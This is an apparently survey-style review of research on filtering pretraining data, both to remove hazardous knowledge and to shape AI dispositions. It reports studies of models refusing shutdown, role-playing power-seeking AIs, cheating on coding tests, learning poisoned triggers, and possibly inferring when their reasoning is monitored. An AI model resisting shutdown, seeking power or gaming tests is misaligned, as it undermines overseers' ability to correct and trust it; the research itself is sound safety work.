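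One data-filtering study removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, the subject closest to medicine. Its models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities.

To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features. They found about 600 features related to medicine in a 9-billion-parameter model. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule lets the whole phrase "insert the catheter" count as medical. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the corpus.

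The experiments filtered medical tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model reads the tokens but does not learn to predict them. In removal, a placeholder replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them. For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, removal caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times, meaning that an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with less than 1/7,000 of the training compute. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30 times.

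The figure of 7,000 may overstate how much medical knowledge filtering removed. A model that never had to predict the word "catheter" in training gives it a very low probability, which raises the loss on medical text whatever else the model has learned. Shilov and colleagues correct for this effect in some of their experiments. However, the filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, with little or no decline in other subjects, so filtering did remove medical knowledge.

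Rathi and Radford found that a model trained with medical tokens removed from its data could still learn to recognise medical questions it should refuse. After refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more harmless requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

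### When the filter misses some of the text

Experiments suggest that the first missed documents can do the most harm in practice, whereas in the threshold model the first $k-1$ do none. Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, and tried to filter out the Spanish. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled, so the filter missed them. The model's loss on Spanish fell quickly when even a few Spanish stories remained.

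Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a filter with much lower recall. They trained 800-million-parameter models on general text plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. When they labelled only half of the data, the filter missed about half of the text it was meant to remove. Filtering then had very little effect, as the model performed as well on the targeted subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

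Rathi and Radford tested noisy labels by flipping them at random. Their best classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. If $q$ is the probability of a flip, the error rate becomes

$$1 - 0.89\,(1-q) - 0.11\,q.$$

Flipping 5% of the labels raises it from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect.

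Token filtering worked well despite an error rate of 11%, even though a few hundred documents can teach a model a trigger. This is probably partly because there is no single threshold of data at which a model learns a capability as broad as medicine. A model may also learn less from a medical word when the filter has removed the medical words around it, whereas a missed document still contains its full explanation.

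A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text. Rathi and Radford varied how much text their classifier removed and found that, in large enough models, aggressive filtering gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge. At any given model size, though, more aggressive filtering made the model worse at everything. They also trained strong classifiers on labels from weak ones. The strong token classifier became more accurate than the weak one it learned from, but the strong document classifier became less accurate.

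Gradient routing is another approach, designed to work even when the filter misses some documents. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, lets the documents identified as hazardous update mainly or only that part, and deletes it after training. Hazardous documents that the filter misses can update the whole network, but Shilov and colleagues found that they mostly changed the reserved part, perhaps because it already handled similar text.

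Roland and colleagues used a version of this method in their experiment with half the labels missing. The resulting model did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. It learned less about those subjects than the filtered model did, but still knew a lot about them. Shilov and colleagues' version also needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

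### Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model on the text that was filtered out. Filtering makes this harder than methods applied after training do, but it may still be cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than \$100 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable data.

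Obtaining the data may cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over \$200,000 for producing the WMDP datasets and tests. Dangerous material might be harder to assemble than these harmless substitutes, though it is unclear how much an attacker would need.

Filtering alone keeps knowledge out of a model, but nothing in training opposes the model learning it later. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding papers that a language model had rewritten to contain false biology. The models then learned slightly more slowly during fine-tuning, but before fine-tuning they often scored higher on questions testing hazardous knowledge. The false papers may have taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

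In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with suppression, which also uses the documents that a filter has already found. They removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the corpus's tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each 1-billion-parameter model had to train on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

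| Training method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million |

Suppression multiplied the number of tokens by about 20, and its advantage over filtering grew with model size. The side effects were modest, though biology was affected more than other subjects. Suppression resembles correcting harmful fine-tuning examples instead of deleting them, because it counteracts the unwanted text as well as leaving it out.

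Still, two million tokens is not much text, and the test measured how well the models predicted medical papers, which a model can get better at by learning their style and vocabulary. The suppressed model's advantage over token filtering on medical questions had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning, after roughly 16 million tokens.

### Larger models and larger corpora

Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, testing models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues found the same for models of up to 5 billion. Both studies compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The gap between them can therefore grow even if larger filtered models know more about the removed subject, as long as the unfiltered models improve faster.

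Maiwald and colleagues show this in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, using the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements.

| Gain in correlation from the smallest to the largest model | Unfiltered | Filtered |
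|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other proteins | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The filter worked selectively, but the filtered models still improved on viral proteins by about 36% as much as the unfiltered models did, even though they trained on none. Most of the filter's effect came from one family, the retroviruses. Fine-tuning the largest model on the removed proteins restored its ability to predict viral sequences and cost at most about \$80.

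A larger corpus also needs a filter with higher recall. If the share of hazardous documents stays constant, a corpus 20 times as large contains 20 times as many. If 250 are still enough to teach the capability, the filter has to cut the share it misses from 2.5% to 0.125%. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, which would make filtering less effective beyond some model size. They found no sign of this in their experiments, but their models are far smaller than the most capable ones.

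### Inferring removed facts from the remaining text

Even a filter that removes every hazardous document might not be enough, because a model could infer their contents from harmless ones. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. No document identified the city, but the model could say that it was Paris and use this to answer other questions. It did so without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances in its prompt.

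The $m$ in the recall calculation has to include documents like these. A content filter would keep them, since a distance between two cities is not hazardous. Testing the filter on obviously hazardous documents would not reveal that it misses these. Attribution might help in principle, because it doesn't depend on what a document appears to be about. But if many documents give overlapping hints, each would again have almost no leave-one-out effect.

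It is less clear how much this threatens filtering. The model had already learned about Paris in pretraining, including where it is, and only had to connect the unnamed city with it. To work out a laboratory procedure that no document describes, the model would have to produce something new. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models can learn to combine several facts without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data. A few scattered hints may therefore not be enough.

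The filtering experiments provide more direct evidence of whether models can infer removed material from the remaining data. The corpus in *Deep Ignorance* still contained a large amount of science, yet the filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the hazardous questions, so they evidently hadn't inferred enough to answer them. The protein models did learn something about viruses from other organisms, probably because some of the same physical rules apply to both. Inference from the remaining data therefore probably matters most when the removed subject follows general principles and least when it consists of arbitrary details.

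A capable model could also work out a removed fact by reasoning while it answers a question. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still be useful, because the model would have to write out much more of its reasoning, which a monitor could read. This benefit depends on the model writing down the reasoning it relies on.

### What developers filter

Filtering pretraining data for safety is now common. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google among the developers that do some of it. But in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements and found no precise details of what the developers had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Without these details, outsiders can't estimate the filters' recall.

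*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering a new model's pretraining corpus to remove duplicates, personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. These filters have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Filters tailored to individual harms are planned for future training.

Developers of biological models have used more specific filters. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for Evo 2, a genome model, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The public version of ESM3, a protein model, leaves out many viral proteins. This is easier than filtering web text because databases already record which organism most sequences come from.

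A developer may also want some users, such as vaccine researchers, to have the removed knowledge. Training a separate filtered model for each group of users would be expensive. The modules that Roland and colleagues propose let the developer switch each subject on or off, so one training run can serve several groups. They have not tested how well the modules work after the model is fine-tuned into an assistant.

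The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering can limit some harmful capabilities, but notes its cost, its errors and possible damage to data quality. It adds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, whereas a model can be toxic or comply with harmful requests without such knowledge.

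## Filtering pretraining data to keep out a value or disposition

A filter for virology can search for the names of viruses and laboratory methods, but no word list covers the documents that might teach a model to resist being shut down. These could include a novel in which a computer pleads for its life, a news story reporting that a chatbot did so, and a researcher's essay warning about such machines. *Position* (2026), which examines how alignment techniques could help censors, notes that keyword matching can remove specific facts and events fairly easily, but removing abstract concepts or viewpoints takes a trained classifier.

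A classifier needs a rule for text that condemns the behaviour it is meant to filter out. A filter for dangerous knowledge should remove an essay that condemns a poison but includes the recipe, because the essay still teaches the recipe. When the target is a disposition, the author's attitude may matter a lot. An essay warning about AI systems that resist shutdown could teach a model that AI systems resist shutdown or that they shouldn't, and a developer can't tell which just by reading it.

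### The documents behind a refusal to be shut down

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues traced a 52-billion-parameter model's refusal to be shut down to passages in its training data. The passage ranked most influential was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert. In a separate search limited to passages that shared words with the conversation, the top result was a piece about chronic illness, written as an argument among parts of the body. A filter for text about AI would have left the desert and illness passages in the training data.

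They also traced two answers in which the assistant played a dangerous AI. In one it planned to make paperclips until resources ran out, and in the other it aimed to gain power. For the 52-billion-parameter model, nearly all the most influential passages came from articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) adds that the most influential English passages for the shutdown answer also influenced its Korean and Turkish translations, especially in larger models. Text in other languages may also affect English answers, so a filter that covers only English could miss some sources.

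An influence score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of a passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 1.1. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight answers that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a passage scoring above 1. Such scores are far too low to explain an answer several sentences long, so they concluded that many passages had contributed to each answer. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. By these estimates, a developer who removed that 1% would leave about 48% to 88% of the positive influence in place.

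The rankings are good evidence of which themes relate to an answer, but weaker evidence of what a filter should remove. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the corpus and did not retrain a model without the top passages. They also analysed pretrained models smaller than the assistant that had given the answers. The scores therefore concern how a model became able to give an answer, rather than why the finished assistant gave it.

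Redundancy also makes it hard to rule out a source. Grosse and colleagues took the rankings as evidence that the assistant was imitating its training data, partly because no passages about complex plans ranked highly. But they acknowledged that a model could have learned to plan from so many examples that none of them would rank highly.

### Pretraining with different text about AI

A controlled experiment can change a whole theme in the training data at once. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that examples of existing chatbots in pretraining text overwhelmingly show good behaviour, whereas discussions of future superintelligent systems focus on misalignment. If models adopt the behaviour they read about, warnings about misaligned AI could help cause misalignment. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

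In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and only the text about AI differed. For one model, they used a blocklist that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data to remove most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. For two other models, they kept the natural text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either badly or well.

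The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios, which came from textbooks, had no matching documents.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
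| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |
| Text about AI removed, good examples added | 4% | 4% |

Filtering removed about 50 billion tokens and lowered the rate on the covered scenarios by 14 percentage points. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of good examples lowered it by 36 points. In log-odds, filtering alone lowered the rate by 0.6, good examples alone by 2.1, and the two together by 2.9, slightly more than the sum of the separate effects.

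Adding bad examples made little difference to the rate, although it started at 45% and had plenty of room to rise. The web text may already have contained so much about dangerous AI that more of it was redundant.

The good examples had an advantage because a language model had written them to match scenarios in the test. The results on the other scenarios show that the models had not just memorised answers, but those scenarios had the same format and dealt with similar risks. Stories about virtuous AI characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion, worked much less well. Tice and colleagues suggest that the stories contain too much plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't generalise from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions.

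Filtering also had a drawback. On a personality test, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as Machiavellianism. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to chance.

### What survives later training

All the models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model pretrained on bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, which is hard to explain by self-fulfilling misalignment alone.

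The safety examples in the fine-tuning data were mostly about misuse and toxicity, so adding examples that address deception or power-seeking might have narrowed these gaps. The good examples also did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

Adding the good examples late worked nearly as well. The rate after fine-tuning and preference training was 15.2% when they made up half of an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. On an average of seven capability tests, the models trained on good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower than the unfiltered model, and the filtered model scored about 1 point lower.

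OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a more demanding test. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and trained it on 230,000 of the synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens. One version got good examples, another got bad ones, and a third got neither. The researchers then trained all three to reason, using reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems.

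On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, good examples still helped and bad ones still hurt, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on synthetic documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. On agentic tasks, such as coding tasks the models could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

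These results cast serious doubt on the idea that a developer can instil a disposition with a few hundred thousand documents. They don't rule it out, because OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining and left out safety training. The small amount of text is a less convincing explanation, since Tice and colleagues got most of their effect with 500 million tokens, although OpenAI's model had probably seen much more ordinary text.

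### Keeping some harmful text

The finding that training on bad examples can help fits earlier evidence on toxic language. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text produced toxic language least often but were the worst at identifying it. A model that is bad at recognising toxicity may be harder to train to avoid it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with 1-billion-parameter models. They kept the amount of clean web text constant and varied how much text they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose posts they treated as almost entirely toxic. These posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. The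 table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic before treatment and less toxic after every treatment. Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share directions. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is

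$$\max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

When the entanglement between toxicity and an unrelated feature is close to 1, shifting the model away from toxicity also shifts that feature. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, adding more examples of a rare feature made it less entangled. Simple classifiers could also detect toxicity more accurately from the activations of the model trained on 4chan data.

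The benefit is limited, since toxicity under steering rose again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data. Strong steering also damaged general language prediction more in the model trained on 4chan. The results with weak steering are more convincing because the damage was small and nearly equal across models. Toxicity is also easy to recognise in a single sentence, and nobody has shown that a model needs to read about AI systems deceiving people before it can learn not to deceive them. The results for bad examples are weak evidence for something similar.

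### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

If some exposure to harmful text helps, a developer can keep the text but change its context. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They had a language model rewrite the documents that received intermediate scores so that the new versions explained what was harmful about the originals. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. They turned the most harmful documents into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, then turned those dialogues into educational articles about ethics.

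They also labelled harmful text by inserting a special warning token at random positions in it. While the trained model writes, a search procedure repeatedly estimates how likely that token is to come next in each candidate continuation, and discards the half of the candidates where it is most likely. This lets the developer steer the model away from harmful text it has learned to predict.

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models this way, then gave them all ordinary safety training. All the models then refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems.

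| Pretraining data | Successful attacks after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| Rewritten documents added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Articles about ethics added | 20.0% |
| Warning tokens and search added | About 8% |

Training on only the safest documents made the model less robust than training on everything. The warning token worked much better when the model learned it in pretraining. When the researchers introduced it only during fine-tuning, about 30% of attacks succeeded.

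Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same methods but varied when they began. The methods started at the beginning of training, after 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, or never, and until they started the models trained only on safe text. With ordinary text generation, the pretrained models were safest when the methods started at 20% or 60%, and least safe without them. Starting at the beginning worked best with the search procedure.

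Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, left the harmful text as it was and added comments to about 10% of the documents. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for the model, and had a language model write first-person reflections on what each of these documents meant in light of it. By volume of text, half of the documents with reflections were harmful and half were harmless. Each reflection followed a token that marked the assistant's voice. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only about 0.55% to the training data.

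The experiments tested 3-billion-parameter models, trained on 500 billion tokens, on moral dilemmas that the reflections had not targeted. Models that had seen reflections from the start chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than a model trained on ordinary text. Removing harmful documents, or adding the reflections only near the end of pretraining, brought no such improvement. With smaller models and 100 billion tokens, the advantage over a model trained on ordinary text was only about 2 points, so small experiments may underestimate this method.

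One of their smaller experiments kept the reflections but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents themselves. That model followed the constitution barely better than one trained on ordinary text. Reflections on only harmful or only harmless documents also worked less well than reflections on both.

The improvement on the dilemmas depended on later fine-tuning with answers in the same style as the reflections. Further training on chemistry weakened the values of every model, but those with early reflections stayed ahead of the others. It also raised the success rate of one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 5% safety examples largely reversed the damage.

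The studies partly disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues found that late examples worked almost as well. Minder and colleagues found that only early examples changed choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, although late reflections were enough to make their models refuse harmful requests. Recent examples may be enough for familiar situations, while a broader change in values may take exposure throughout training. OpenAI's results are consistent with this explanation, since its late documents had little effect far from the situations they described.

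### Removal or dilution

A developer who can't find all the documents that teach a value can instead dilute them with counterexamples. If a model's disposition depends on the share of relevant documents that support it, filtering and dilution would both work by lowering that share. In a corpus where 9,000 documents support a harmful value and 1,000 oppose it, the share is 90%.

| Change to the corpus | Supporting | Opposing | Share supporting |
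|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Remove 90% of supporting documents | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Remove 90% of both kinds | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Add 9,000 opposing documents | 9,000 | 10,000 | 47% |

A filter that catches 90% of the documents endorsing a value reduces their share of the documents about that value as much as adding 9,000 new critical documents would, but only if the filter keeps the existing criticism. A filter that can't distinguish warnings from endorsements removes both and leaves the share unchanged. Dilution, which means adding new documents, avoids this problem because the developer writes them and knows which side they take.

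However, the share can't be all that matters, because misalignment still fell substantially when Tice and colleagues used a blocklist that removed good and bad portrayals of AI alike. This is the best evidence for removal, especially since they had not tailored the filter to particular test scenarios, and it worked at least as well on the textbook scenarios as on the others. Removal also suits text that would be useful to a model whatever its values. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching.

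The evidence against removal comes mostly from work on toxic language and harmful requests, where a model has to recognise what it should avoid. Maini and colleagues, Sam and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all found that training on clean text alone made this recognition harder. These findings are a good reason not to filter out all harmful text, but a weaker reason to keep every story about a treacherous AI.

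The best evidence for dilution is that it produced the fall from 45% to 9% with about a tenth as much text as the filter removed, and that much of the gap survived later training. Its main weakness is that counterexamples may fail if they don't cover the situations in which the value would matter, just as more clean text did not stop the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues from teaching a trigger. A developer who chooses dilution doesn't have to find every document that teaches the value, but does have to anticipate where the model might act on it.
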